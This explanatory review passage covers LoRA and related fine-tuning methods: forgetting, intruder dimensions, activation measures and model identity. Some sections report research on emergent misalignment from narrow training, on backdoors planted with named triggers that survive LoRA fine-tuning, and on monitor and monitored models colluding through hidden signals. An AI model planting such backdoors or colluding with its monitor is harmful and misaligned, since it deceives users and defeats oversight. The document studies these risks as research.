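where x is the input that the matrix receives on pretraining text and E is the average over that text. Changes that old inputs never touch cost nothing. If the old inputs are all like x = (3, 0), adding 1 to the weight on the second coordinate leaves the output alone, while adding 1 to the weight on the first shifts it by 3, at a cost of ½ × 9 = 4.5. AdamW and Muon leave a model with differently distributed inputs, with AdamW's concentrated in fewer coordinates. An update from the same optimizer tends to suit the distribution it created, whereas LoRA's two thin matrices generally do not.

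The team proves a version of this, but only up to constant factors and under simplifying assumptions about the activations, one of which they call slightly strong. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. The Muon experiments use a model with about 123 million parameters because the team could not find a suitable larger model pretrained with Muon.

### Where the studies agree, and where they don't

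The 2024 and 2026 measurements are compatible. When each method is tuned for the new task, LoRA tends to learn less and forget less than full fine-tuning, and both teams observed this on Llama 2. At high learning rates, however, LoRA can forget more than full fine-tuning.

The two teams agree about the trade-off on mathematics. Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that full fine-tuning had the advantage there, and Liu and colleagues' wider search over learning rates strengthened that finding. But the LoRA settings that Liu and colleagues list cover only mathematics, so their result does not overturn the earlier one on code, where LoRA had looked better. They also trained Llama for a single pass through the data, while the 2024 experiments ran for up to sixteen. Repeating their search on code, with longer training, would be more informative than another comparison on mathematics.

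The effect of rank depends on what is held fixed. Biderman and colleagues found that higher ranks both learned more and forgot more, so rank can be used to trade learning against forgetting. Liu and colleagues found that higher ranks also gave a somewhat better trade-off between the two. Narula, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical exam questions and report in *Capacity-Gated Forgetting in LoRA Fine-Tuning* that rank had the dominant effect on how much it forgot in 57 other subjects.

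That study also shows that LoRA's low rank may do little on its own to prevent forgetting. At rank 16, the model's forgetting score was 0.352. Replay, the remedy from full fine-tuning, lowered the score even though the original weights were already frozen. Mixing in 100 ordinary examples cut it to 0.142, and 100 examples that the model had generated itself cut it by 80%, to 0.070, with no loss of accuracy on the medical questions.

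### Singular vectors and intruder dimensions

The comparisons so far treat the model as a black box. A separate line of work looks for the source of LoRA's forgetting in the weight matrices themselves, using a standard way of taking a matrix apart, the singular value decomposition:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term takes the input's component along one direction, vᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ and outputs the result along an output direction, uᵢ. These directions are the singular vectors. The vᵢ are at right angles to one another, and so are the uᵢ. The numbers σᵢ are the singular values, listed from largest to smallest. In the earlier example W = [[2, 0], [0, 1]], the singular vectors are the two coordinate axes and the singular values are 2 and 1. The matrix doubles the input's component along the first axis and leaves its component along the second unchanged.

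Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning, the most important vectors nearly all had a close counterpart in the original. After LoRA, some had none. They call such a vector an intruder dimension. More exactly, a singular vector y of the updated matrix is an intruder if

maxᵢ |cos(y, uᵢ)| < ε

where the uᵢ are all the singular vectors of the original matrix and ε is a chosen cutoff, such as 0.5. They usually examined only the ten vectors with the largest singular values.

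A vector can be nearly at right angles to every original singular vector, even though together they can span the whole space, because the space has so many dimensions. In two dimensions, any direction lies within 45 degrees of one of the axes. But in 4,096 dimensions, a vector made of equal parts of every axis has a cosine of only 1/√4096, about 0.016, with each of them. An intruder is a blend of many directions that were separate in the original matrix, and LoRA gives that blend a large singular value of its own.

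The team used Llama 2 checkpoints from Biderman and colleagues. LoRA models had intruders at ranks up to 256, while fully fine-tuned models had almost none. An adapter trained on mathematics at rank 2,048 had none and looked much like full fine-tuning. Across the RoBERTa runs at different learning rates, the number of intruders correlated strongly with forgetting (rank correlation 0.97). The correlation was weaker in the Llama models, at 0.59. The number of intruders had no significant relation to accuracy on the new task in either case.

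### How strong an update has to be

This left open when an intruder appears. In July 2026, Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, derived a formula for it. They treat the adapter as something with a volume control:

W + sγBA

At s = 0 this is the original matrix, at s = 1 it is the matrix with the adapter as trained, and at s = 2 the adapter has twice its trained effect. The formula predicts that an intruder appears once s passes

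s* = θ̄ / (γσ₁(BA))

Here γ is LoRA's scaling factor and σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of the update, so the denominator measures the update's strength in its strongest direction. The numerator θ̄ measures how strong a new direction must be to stand out in this particular matrix. It depends only on the singular values of W. For a square matrix with p of them,

θ̄ = 1/φ(z), where φ(z) = (1/p) Σᵢ z/(z² − σᵢ²)

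and z is a point slightly above σ₁, because φ is infinite at σ₁ itself.

Suppose a matrix has 1,000 singular values, one equal to 2 and the rest equal to 1, and take z one per cent above the largest, at 2.02. Then φ is about 0.68 and θ̄ is about 1.47. If an adapter has γ = 2 and σ₁(BA) = 0.5, then

s* = 1.47 / (2 × 0.5) = 1.47

so the formula predicts no intruder at the trained strength of 1, but it does predict one if someone turns the adapter up to 1.5. If longer training or a higher learning rate had raised σ₁(BA) to 0.8, s* would be 1.47/1.6, or about 0.92, and the adapter would already have an intruder as trained. The new direction does not need to be as strong as the matrix's largest singular value, which is 2 here.

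The derivation assumes that the update points in a random direction relative to the singular vectors of W. Trained updates don't quite do this, and their intruders typically appear at a strength 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than predicted. The result also depends somewhat on the exact value of z. In the main language models tested, raising z from 0.01% to 3% above σ₁ typically changed θ̄ by a little more than a factor of two.

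To test the formula, Xie and Alanwar trained 18 adapters on seven base models. For each of 9,840 adapted matrices, they increased s in steps over a hundredfold range and recorded the value at which the first intruder appeared. The formula's prediction was within a factor of two of that value for 82% of the matrices, and for 81% in six adapters that other people had trained and published.

That score is less impressive than it sounds, because thresholds within one adapter tend to be similar, and assigning every matrix its adapter's median threshold scores 83%. However, finding that median requires running the scans first, and a single number per adapter doesn't show which matrices are most at risk. The formula's ranking of matrices, by contrast, had a correlation of 0.66 with the measured ranking. Given one matrix with an intruder at the trained strength and one without, the formula would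 rank the first as more at risk about 89% of the time.

However, it cannot give a complete forecast before training. θ̄ requires only the original weights, but σ₁(BA) must come from the trained adapter or from an earlier run with similar settings.

### Turning an adapter up

Adjusting the adapter's strength also shows directly what happens to the combined model. Xie and Alanwar measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, on Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 6 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. Their comparison included a rank-256 adapter trained on mathematics for Llama 3.1 8B and a rank-16 adapter trained on instructions for a Qwen model.

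| Adapter strength s | Perplexity, Llama with mathematics adapter | Perplexity, Qwen with instruction adapter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| 1 (as trained) | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 13.7 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 15,562 | 7.8 |

At strength 4, the Llama model can no longer predict ordinary English, even though its frozen weights are the same in all four rows. The Qwen model barely changes over the same range. The median matrix develops its first intruder at a strength of 1.74 in the Llama adapter and 3.80 in the Qwen adapter.

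The same held more generally. Across 16 adapters, perplexity first exceeded 1.5 times its original value at a strength that was, on average, about 1.4 times the median intruder threshold. This strength and the threshold had a rank correlation of 0.86.

The table does not by itself show that intruders cause the damage. Doubling s doubles the whole update, including the parts that create no new singular vectors, and a large enough change will ruin any network.

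### Do intruders cause the forgetting?

Shuttleworth and colleagues tested whether intruders cause forgetting by shrinking them after training. In each matrix, they multiplied the largest singular value belonging to an intruder by a factor λ below 1 and left everything else unchanged. With λ = 0.3 on a Llama 2 model trained on mathematics at rank 256, accuracy on the new task fell by 0.1% and forgetting fell by 33.3%. Making intruders stronger increased forgetting.

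As a control, they shrank original singular vectors of similar size, and this made forgetting worse. The control is weak because the original vectors carry the abilities under test, so shrinking them should hurt performance regardless of what intruders do. In the mathematics example, two thirds of the forgetting also remained after they shrank the top intruder in each matrix. Other intruders may account for some of the remainder, but the paper's claim that forgetting is "vastly localized" in intruders is stronger than this result supports.

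Xie and Alanwar ran a better-controlled experiment that separated the size of a change from its location. They divided a Mistral model's matrices into those that the formula predicted would be above their thresholds with the adapter at double strength and those it predicted would be below. Then they scaled up the adapter in one group at a time, adding the same total amount of change each time. Perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they scaled up the first group and to 39 when they scaled up the second.

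On Qwen and Llama, the same experiment gave a difference of only about 1.5 times. According to the paper, matching the total also pushed some of the second group over their thresholds, which would understate the effect. Even so, the Mistral figure is an extreme case. The Mistral adapter had intruders in 91% of its matrices as trained, compared with 8% to 17% for the comparable Qwen and Llama adapters.

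They also built artificial updates of equal size and added them to about two dozen Qwen matrices. Concentrating the change in one random direction produced intruders in every matrix, at the predicted strength. Concentrating it along the matrix's own strongest directions produced none at any strength. Spreading it over 16 random directions produced intruders only once the update was three times as strong. Intruders therefore come from changes that are both concentrated and in a new direction.

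On this account, the learning rate affects forgetting through σ₁(BA). Retraining the Mistral adapter at half the rate reduced the share of matrices with intruders from 91% to 27%. Forgetting, measured as the rise in perplexity, fell from 4.71 to 1.12, while the GSM8K score rose from 64.6% to 68.8%. Halving the rate made little difference for Qwen, whose adapter was already well below most of its thresholds.

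The team also tried limiting each matrix's update to 70% of its own threshold, which cut Mistral's forgetting by 62%. But scaling all the updates down by the same factor worked about equally well. For preserving a model's abilities, the adapter's overall strength seems to matter more than how that strength is divided among the layers.

### Forgetting without intruders

Full fine-tuning seldom produces intruders because it makes small changes in many directions. Biderman and colleagues analyzed continued pretraining on code and found that approximating the change to a weight matrix took a rank 10 to 100 times that of a typical LoRA adapter. Xie and Alanwar fully fine-tuned Qwen and Llama and found the change spread over roughly 350 to 400 directions per matrix. The strongest new direction typically reached less than 1% of the threshold.

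In Shuttleworth and colleagues' comparisons, the fully fine-tuned models had almost no intruder dimensions but forgot more than the LoRA models. Many small changes can evidently add up to a lot of forgetting without giving any matrix a new leading direction. Counting intruder dimensions may help someone choose between two LoRA adapters for the same model, but it can't be used to tell whether LoRA or full fine-tuning preserved more of the original model.

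## How small trained modules change representations and behaviour

An adapter's parameter count gives little idea of how much it will change the combined model. In *PEFT-Arena*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on worked solutions to mathematics problems, with each of ten PEFT methods and with full fine-tuning. They then tested each model on mathematics and on general ability, measured as the average score on three tests of instruction following, factual knowledge and reasoning. The table shows some of the results.

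| Method | Trained parameters (millions) | Mathematics (%) | General ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 35.3 | 47.0 |
| Orthogonal fine-tuning | 17.6 | 46.9 | 44.4 |
| KeepLoRA, rank 8 | 20.2 | 40.5 | 43.8 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 20.2 | 42.5 | 39.2 |
| PiSSA, rank 8 | 20.2 | 44.5 | 24.8 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 80.7 | 45.4 | 38.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 7,610 | 50.6 | 34.2 |

At rank 8, KeepLoRA lost about 3 points of general ability, LoRA about 8 and PiSSA about 22, although all three trained the same number of parameters. They differ in which directions of the weight matrices they change. PiSSA starts its thin matrices from the largest singular values of the original weight matrix and freezes the rest, so in effect it trains the strongest part of that matrix. KeepLoRA steers its updates away from that part. PiSSA lost almost twice as much general ability as full fine-tuning, with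 less than 0.3% as many trained parameters. LoRA lost only one more point when it had four times as many parameters.

The smallest modules sometimes did harm too. VeRA, a LoRA variant that trains only scaling factors for fixed matrices, used 1.4 million parameters. Training it on medical questions left general ability unchanged but cut the medical score from 46.4% to 28.5%. Reinforcement learning again did less harm than supervised training. General ability rose by 1.3 points when the team used reinforcement learning to train the rank-8 LoRA adapter on mathematics.

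### Comparing activations

Researchers can see how fine-tuning has changed a network internally by running the same texts through the original and combined models and comparing the activations at a given layer. The original model's activations form a matrix X₀, with one row per text, and the combined model's form X₁. Subtracting each column's average from its entries centers both matrices on zero.

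Comparing the numbers one by one is too strict for some purposes, because a network can hold the same information along different axes. Linear CKA (centered kernel alignment), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019, compares the pattern of similarities among the texts instead:

CKA = ‖X₁ᵀX₀‖² / (‖X₀ᵀX₀‖ ‖X₁ᵀX₁‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the two patterns match up to an overall scale. The Procrustes residual asks how much difference remains after the best possible rotation or reflection R:

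residual = min ‖X₁R − X₀‖ / ‖X₀‖, over all R with RᵀR = I

It is zero when a rotation or reflection accounts for the whole change. The next table shows both measures for four texts and a layer with only two activations. Training has rotated every text's activations by 90 degrees in one version and set the second activation to zero in the other.

| | Original | Rotated | Flattened |
|---|---|---|---|
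| Text 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| Text 2 | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) | (−2, 0) |
| Text 3 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Text 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| CKA with original | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Procrustes residual | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |

The rotation changes every text's activations but preserves the distances between texts, so CKA stays at 1. For any rotation R, if X₁ = X₀R, then X₁X₁ᵀ = X₀RRᵀX₀ᵀ = X₀X₀ᵀ, so the similarities between texts stay the same.

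A CKA of 1 doesn't guarantee the same output. If the next step is frozen and selects the larger coordinate, it selects the first coordinate for text 1 in the original model but the second after the rotation. A rotation is harmless only if the later layers change to match it, which frozen layers can't do. CKA can also stay high when information is lost. In the flattened version, no later layer can distinguish text 3 from text 4, but CKA is 0.97 because most of the variation was in the first coordinate.

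### Orthogonal fine-tuning

Orthogonal fine-tuning, the method with the best trade-off in Huang and colleagues' mathematics results, builds this kind of rotation into the weights. Instead of adding an update to W, it multiplies W by a trained matrix R with RᵀR = I, so the layer computes h = RWx. The singular values of RW are those of W, and the output vector keeps its length. To make sure that R is always a rotation, the method trains a matrix Q with Qᵀ = −Q and computes

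R = (I + Q)(I − Q)⁻¹

When Q is zero, R is the identity and the layer is unchanged. In practice, R consists of small blocks along the diagonal, which keeps the number of trained parameters low.

The earlier two-by-two example shows that this constraint doesn't fix the answer. With W = [[2, 0], [0, 1]] and x = (1, 1), the original output is (2, 1). If training produces

Q = [[0, −0.5], [0.5, 0]], then R = [[0.6, −0.8], [0.8, 0.6]]

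and the new output is (0.4, 2.2). It has the same length as before, √5, but the larger coordinate is now the second.

Huang and colleagues measured activations on the general-ability questions in 20 fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and a three-billion-parameter Llama model, and compared them with the originals. Models with more distorted activations had forgotten more. The correlation with forgetting was 0.71 for the Procrustes residual and −0.76 for CKA. These are averages by method at one representative location in the network:

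| Method | Procrustes residual | CKA | General ability lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal fine-tuning | 0.128 | 0.934 | 7.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.164 | 0.865 | 17.3 |
| LoRA | 0.181 | 0.856 | 16.0 |
| PiSSA | 0.438 | 0.440 | 34.6 |

LoRA distorted the activations slightly more than full fine-tuning, even though it froze the original weights. PiSSA's results are so extreme that they probably strengthen the correlations. Rank correlations, which are less sensitive to outliers, were 0.57 for the residual and −0.71 for CKA. The study doesn't establish that distortion causes forgetting, and Huang and colleagues call the measures diagnostics rather than a causal theory.

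Orthogonal fine-tuning worked less well on Llama. With a similar number of parameters, it lost 12.3 points of general ability after mathematics training, compared with 16.5 for LoRA. After medical training, it scored lower on medicine than the original model. Training more parameters also weakened its advantage. On Qwen, doubling the block size to 64 raised the loss of general ability after mathematics training from 2.6 points to 11.

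Some of the damage came from training further than necessary. The team scaled the trained rotation between 0 (the original model) and 1 (the model as trained). At 0.4, Qwen scored 48.1% in mathematics and 47.5% in general ability, both higher than at 1.

### Traces of the training topic

Fine-tuning on a narrow topic also changes a model's activations on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this change can be enough to identify the topic. They studied 33 fine-tuned versions of seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, for example about baking cakes. Six were trained on harmful advice, six were trained to play a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

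The team ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through each fine-tuned model and the model it came from. At the middle layer, they subtracted one set of activations from the other and averaged the result over all the texts, separately for each of the first five tokens:

δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original)

Averaging removes whatever varies from text to text. If fine-tuning shifts the activations for three texts by (0.5, 0.2), (0.5, −0.3) and (0.5, 0.1), the average shift is (0.5, 0), which is the part they share.

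They then turned δ into words in two ways. First, they inserted it into a short prompt and checked which next tokens the model assigned high probability. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Second, they added a multiple of δ to the model's activations while it generated text. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the same model wrote "Triple the risk to make returns?"

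To measure how informative this was, the team gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also put five prompts to both models. It identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the 33 models, as graded by a second language model. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The team also compared five of the false-fact models with versions that had never had chat training. The narrow topic was just as easy to identify, even though these comparisons also included the much larger change that chat training makes.

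CKA and the Procrustes residual can miss a constant shift in activations because both measures subtract the average first. If fine-tuning added exactly (0.5, 0) to every activation, CKA would be 1 and the residual 0. A model can therefore pass a test of representation geometry even when its activations have a constant shift that reveals its training topic.

Minder and colleagues think the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by always favouring cakes. They tested this by resetting the activations along δ to the original model's values and leaving the rest unchanged. As expected, this made predictions on the training documents worse for all three models they tried. On ordinary text, it improved predictions for Qwen and Llama. The result for Gemma was unclear because resetting unrelated directions also made its predictions worse.

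Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces. One part ordinary text to ten parts narrow data made a large difference, and with equal amounts the agents could no longer reliably identify the topic. But a small Llama model trained on the mixture also learned the false facts less well. The team recommends mixing in as much unrelated text as the training goal allows, and cautions that other artifacts may remain. It also warns researchers against using narrowly trained models as stand-ins for ordinary chat models, because broad chat training left few traces or none.

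The absence of a trace is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning preserved the original model. Chat training changes a model's behavior a great deal, but its varied examples share no single topic that the average could reveal.

### Misalignment from narrow training

A small module can also change behavior far outside its training topic. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that chat models fine-tuned to write insecure code began giving harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. Matched control training did not have this effect. Turner and colleagues then produced emergent misalignment with rank-one LoRA, using data such as risky financial advice.

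Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment with one rank-one adapter on Qwen2.5-14B. At rank one, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so the adapted matrix computes

h = Wx + γ(a·x)b

The adapter always adds a multiple of b, and the input determines only the size and sign of that multiple. Rao and colleagues set γ to 256, so if a·x is 0.01 for one input and 0.02 for another, the adapter adds 2.56b for the first and 5.12b for the second. Even on the largest matrix in one of this model's layers, an adapter like this has fewer than 20,000 trained numbers, compared with 14 billion frozen ones.

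The adapter was trained on risky answers to questions about money. It was then tested on eight harmless questions about other subjects, with 50 answers sampled for each. A language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, the second threshold being there to exclude gibberish. The share of misaligned answers rose sharply soon after training began. A rank-32 adapter throughout the network gave similar results.

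The adapter probably made the frozen network more likely to give bad advice it could already produce, since a single direction has no room to store new bad advice on many subjects. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) supports this explanation. Its experiments produced the same effect without training an adapter, by adding one vector, built from differences between average activations, to a Qwen model as it ran. The effect was strongest when the vector was added at middle layers and at moderate strength.

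The misalignment is broad but uneven. Rao and colleagues' model gave bad answers to innocent questions, but they saw no strong effect on a standard test of harmful requests. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested LoRA-trained models with 32 billion parameters on a wider range of questions. Average harmlessness varied from 73 to 99 out of 100, depending on the question. The original model's activations for a question predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in these scores.

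It is less certain how easily the damage can be reversed. Rao and colleagues first found that 40 examples of safe financial advice restored good behavior, and that a second round of risky advice then had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the answers were similar in length, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the second round misaligned the model again.

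### Why good behavior seems to spread less

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's Claude models often change their behavior only in narrow contexts. This observation isn't specifically about LoRA, but it seems hard to reconcile with a rank-one adapter that spreads bad behavior from finance to other subjects.

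Part of the conflict over how broadly training generalizes may come from different standards of success. If training changes behavior in 30% of unrelated situations, researchers will report that a harmful behavior spread alarmingly, but that training for honesty or courage failed in 70% of cases.

The training data also differ. In the risky-advice set, every example pushes the model in the same direction, and none shows it behaving normally on other topics. Zhang and colleagues found that such training moved the activations for training questions and unrelated questions in similar directions. They tried different learning-rate schedules, but none clearly reduced the general harm while learning the narrow data equally well. They also cite Soligo and colleagues, who found that training reached a general tendency towards harm more easily than one confined to the topic. Training for good character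 usually starts from a model that already behaves well in most situations, so improving its behaviour in general would do little to lower the loss. What it still has to learn may be specific to the examples.

Good behavior can carry over to new situations when the training supplies a reason for it. Anthropic's alignment researchers improved Claude's behavior on tests very unlike the training material by using documents about its constitution (the company's statement of how Claude should act) and stories about admirable AIs. Training only on demonstrations of good behavior was often not enough. The effect of fine-tuning also depends on what the model learned earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents describing different principles, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning, and the models ended up with different values.

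A direct test of whether harmful training spreads further than good training would train two adapters of the same size on the same questions, one with harmful answers and one with good answers of equal length. The starting model would need to be able to become either better or worse, and both adapters would be scored by how many answers they changed on the same set of unrelated situations. If the harmful training still spread further, the asymmetry would be real. If the gap closed, the difference would lie in the data, the starting model and the scoring. Mixing ordinary conversations into both training sets would then show how much of the spread depends on every example encouraging the same kind of behavior.

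### When LoRA preserves a backdoor

Preserving a model's earlier behavior is desirable only if that behavior was desirable. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) planted backdoors in BERT, RoBERTa and a Llama model. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model give an attacker's chosen answer whenever a certain trigger appears. The trigger was either the meaningless word "mn" or the sentence "I watched this 3D movie", and it worked more than 95% of the time. They then fine-tuned each model on clean data, as an unsuspecting user might. The next table shows how often the trigger still worked after the models were trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

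| Model and trigger | After full fine-tuning (%) | After LoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, word | 77.6 | 99.7 |
| BERT, sentence | 68.2 | 100 |
| RoBERTa, word | 13.8 | 99.7 |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 9.4 | 87.1 |
| Llama, word | 33.7 | 100 |
| Llama, sentence | 14.2 | 100 |

All twelve models classified between 92% and 96% of ordinary reviews correctly, so a normal accuracy test would not have exposed the trigger. Full fine-tuning did not reliably remove it either. On a test of grammaticality, the trigger still worked at least 98% of the time for every model, and on customer reviews it survived full fine-tuning in Llama.

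Clean data contain no triggers, so nothing in the training directly opposes the backdoor. It disappears only if the new learning happens to overpower it. For a simplified model with one linear layer, Luong and Chen prove that the right answer wins on a triggered input once the scaling factor on the LoRA update exceeds

s* = (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

Here σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of the original matrix and of the update. ρ_bd measures how strongly the trigger favors the wrong answer, and ρ_eff measures how strongly the update favors the right one, minus the update's response to the trigger. With σ_pre = 10, σ_Δ = 0.5, ρ_bd = 0.3 and ρ_eff = 0.5, the threshold is (0.3 / 0.5) × (10 / 0.5) = 12. An adapter with a scale of 2 would be well below it.

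The measured LoRA updates were far weaker than the matrices they modified. Increasing the scale of the update on Llama after training had almost no effect on the backdoor at first, then removed it abruptly. At a scale of 128, however, accuracy on ordinary reviews also fell. Strong updates also produce intruder dimensions and damage general abilities, so a weak update preserves useful knowledge but leaves the backdoor in place.

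Luong and Chen's remedy randomly switches off a tenth of the original weights during training, so the update has to learn more of the task. It also discourages the update from using the original matrix's directions, and strengthens the update afterwards. With this remedy, the trigger word worked only 2.3% of the time on the film-review version of Llama. The update was still low-rank, so low rank cannot have been the main obstacle. The remedy did less well on grammaticality, where the trigger sentence still worked 60% of the time for BERT and 75% for RoBERTa.

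Even where the remedy succeeds, switching off a separately stored update brings the backdoor back, because the original file still holds the poisoned weights.

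## When two trained models count as the same model

Llama 3.1 8B answers differently with a sarcastic adapter than without it, though it uses the same eight billion frozen weights in both cases. Two people can agree on these facts and still disagree about whether this is one model or two, because they use different criteria for what makes models the same.

Philosophers distinguish two senses of "the same". Things are qualitatively identical if they have the same properties, as two downloads of one file do. They are numerically identical if they are one thing, as when two colleagues use a single copy on the office server. A thing can change its properties and remain numerically the same. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) gives the example of a young tree that grows into an oak. A log that burns to ash, by contrast, no longer exists. Adaptation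 changes how the running system behaves, so the combined model is not qualitatively identical to the original. It is less obvious whether it is the original in a changed state or a new model.

The Ship of Theseus, an ancient puzzle that Plutarch records, shows why this has no single answer. Shipwrights replace a ship's planks one at a time until none of the old ones remain. If "the same ship" means the same timber, the ship has gone. If it means the same vessel in continuous use, it is still there. Nobody has to choose between these answers, because "same" is incomplete until someone adds "same what". A criterion of identity, as Ferrario sets it out, therefore belongs to a kind K of thing:

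x is the same K as y if and only if R(x, y)

For sets, R is "has the same members as". R must always be an equivalence relation, which means that everything bears R to itself, that if x bears R to y, then y bears R to x, and that if x bears R to y and y bears R to z, then x bears R to z. Some common ways of comparing models fail this last condition, transitivity.

### The same stored weights

The strictest criterion requires every stored number to match. It is useful when distributing files, because someone who downloads Llama can use it to check that the copy is unaltered. Two models with the same architecture and weights also compute the same function, apart from rounding differences between machines.

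The reverse does not hold. Glukhov (2026), in *Position*, a paper on model identity for the machine-learning conference ICML, points out that reordering a network's hidden units changes the stored weights and leaves the function alone. Take a network with one input and two hidden units:

f(x) = 3 max(0, 2x) + 5 max(0, 1 − x)

The file lists the incoming weights as (2, −1), the biases as (0, 1) and the outgoing weights as (3, 5). Swapping the two units turns these into (−1, 2), (1, 0) and (5, 3). All six positions now hold a different number, but the sum is the same for every x. At x = 0.5, for example, both versions give 5.5. A layer of ten hidden units has 3,628,800 possible orders, and the numbers of orders for separate layers multiply.

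Rotations add infinitely many more versions of the same model. Attention compares a query vector q with a key vector k by their dot product, and rotating both by the same matrix R doesn't change that product, because (Rq)·(Rk) = q·k.

Glukhov's remedy is a "gauge fix", a rule that picks one representative from all the equivalent versions. For example, sorting hidden units by their incoming weight, smallest first, turns both files above into (−1, 2), (1, 0), (5, 3), so they are now identical. Each rule handles only the symmetry it was written for, so sorting hidden units does not remove differences caused by rotations.

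With PEFT, whether two models count as the same also depends on which weights the comparison covers. A base model stays the same with any unmerged adapter if the comparison covers only the original weights, but switching an adapter on makes it a different model if the comparison covers all the weights in use, including the adapter's.

### The same function

Two models are the same by this criterion if they give the same output for every input, so the order of the hidden units no longer matters. Engineers who replace one component of a larger program want this kind of sameness, because the rest of the program then works as before.

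The difficulty is knowing that it holds. A single differing output refutes it, but no finite number of matching outputs can establish it. Suppose f(x) = 2x and the tests use the inputs 1, 2 and 3. Another function,

g(x) = 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

passes all three tests. At x = 4, f gives 8 and g gives 14. Testing 4 as well would rule out g, but multiplying the added term by (x − 4) produces a new function that passes all four. The backdoored classifiers in Luong and Chen's experiments are a real case, since they handled ordinary film reviews well while still obeying the trigger.

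Random sampling offers a weaker assurance. If two models agree on all 3,000 prompts drawn at random from some source, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about one in a thousand prompts from that source. An attacker's trigger is unlikely to come from that source, so this test would probably miss it.

Functions can be compared by proof as well as by testing. The two networks with swapped units can be proved equivalent algebraically, and so can a LoRA adapter and its merged version in exact arithmetic. Glukhov's conclusion that functional behavior provides no stable criterion of identity is therefore too strong as a general claim. But these proofs require access to the weights, so the conclusion does hold for a regulator or customer who can only send prompts to someone else's model.

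### The same lineage

The forum post *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* distinguishes two criteria. Models have the same "pretrain identity" if they come from one pretraining run, and the same "parameter identity" only if their weights match exactly. Sarcastic and poetic versions of Llama, for example, have the same pretrain identity but different parameter identities.

The post is mainly about AI systems that might collude. A developer may use one model to monitor another and fine-tune both from the same base. Their weights differ, but shared training makes it more likely that both have the same misaligned goals and that each can recognize signals the other hides in its text. The developer therefore has reason to treat them as the same model when judging the risk of collusion.

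The post lists several links between two outputs besides shared weights, including shared text, memory, training rewards and activations. It notes that in an ordinary transformer, two outputs depend on the same activations if one model produced both and the texts begin the same way. Activated LoRA is an exception because its combined model has exactly the same activations as the original up to the activation point, even though the two have different parameters.

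A model's lineage guarantees very little about what it can do. Fine-tuning with PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, nearly halved a Qwen model's general ability, but the result still descended from Qwen. Descent also runs in only one direction, so it can't be the test for whether two models are the same.

Side networks are a problem for "comes from the same pretraining run as", which otherwise looks like a better candidate, because the relation is not transitive when a system can come from two runs. Suppose a frozen Llama model runs beside a side network that started as a pruned Qwen model. The combined model shares one pretraining run with Llama and another with Qwen, but Llama and Qwen share none with each other.

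### The same character

Most users know a model by its name, its manner and what it will and won't do, because they never see its weights or training records. If a company moves its assistant to a new base model and trains it to behave as before, its customers may reasonably say they still have the same assistant. By the same standard, the eleven personas that Maiya and colleagues trained on one Llama model are all different characters.

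Character is an unstable criterion, since an instruction in the prompt can change it without any training. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask in *Where is the Mind?* what, if anything, has the beliefs and desires that a language model appears to have. The candidates include the model itself, the hardware running it, and the "virtual instance", which is the model as it takes part in one conversation. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the model as the answer, partly because its behavior varies so much with context. He prefers the "thread", which continues even if a service switches to another model halfway through a conversation.

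Beckmann and Butlin think the virtual instance is a stronger candidate than the thread, because attention carries far more information from one token to the next than the written transcript does. They calculate that in Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate links to earlier positions. They also defend two views on which a persona helps define the individual. If someone switches on an adapter mid-conversation, the virtual-instance view gives no clear answer unless we specify whether "the model" means the base model or the combined one.

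Two systems with exactly the same character would still be two separate systems. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) argues that two systems can realize the same "functional self" and remain separate candidates for moral concern. It also reports, from Douglas and colleagues' *The Artificial Self* (2026), that telling a model what it is can change its behavior and what it reports about itself. A developer who tells a model what criterion they use for sameness may therefore change the character that the criterion is supposed to track.

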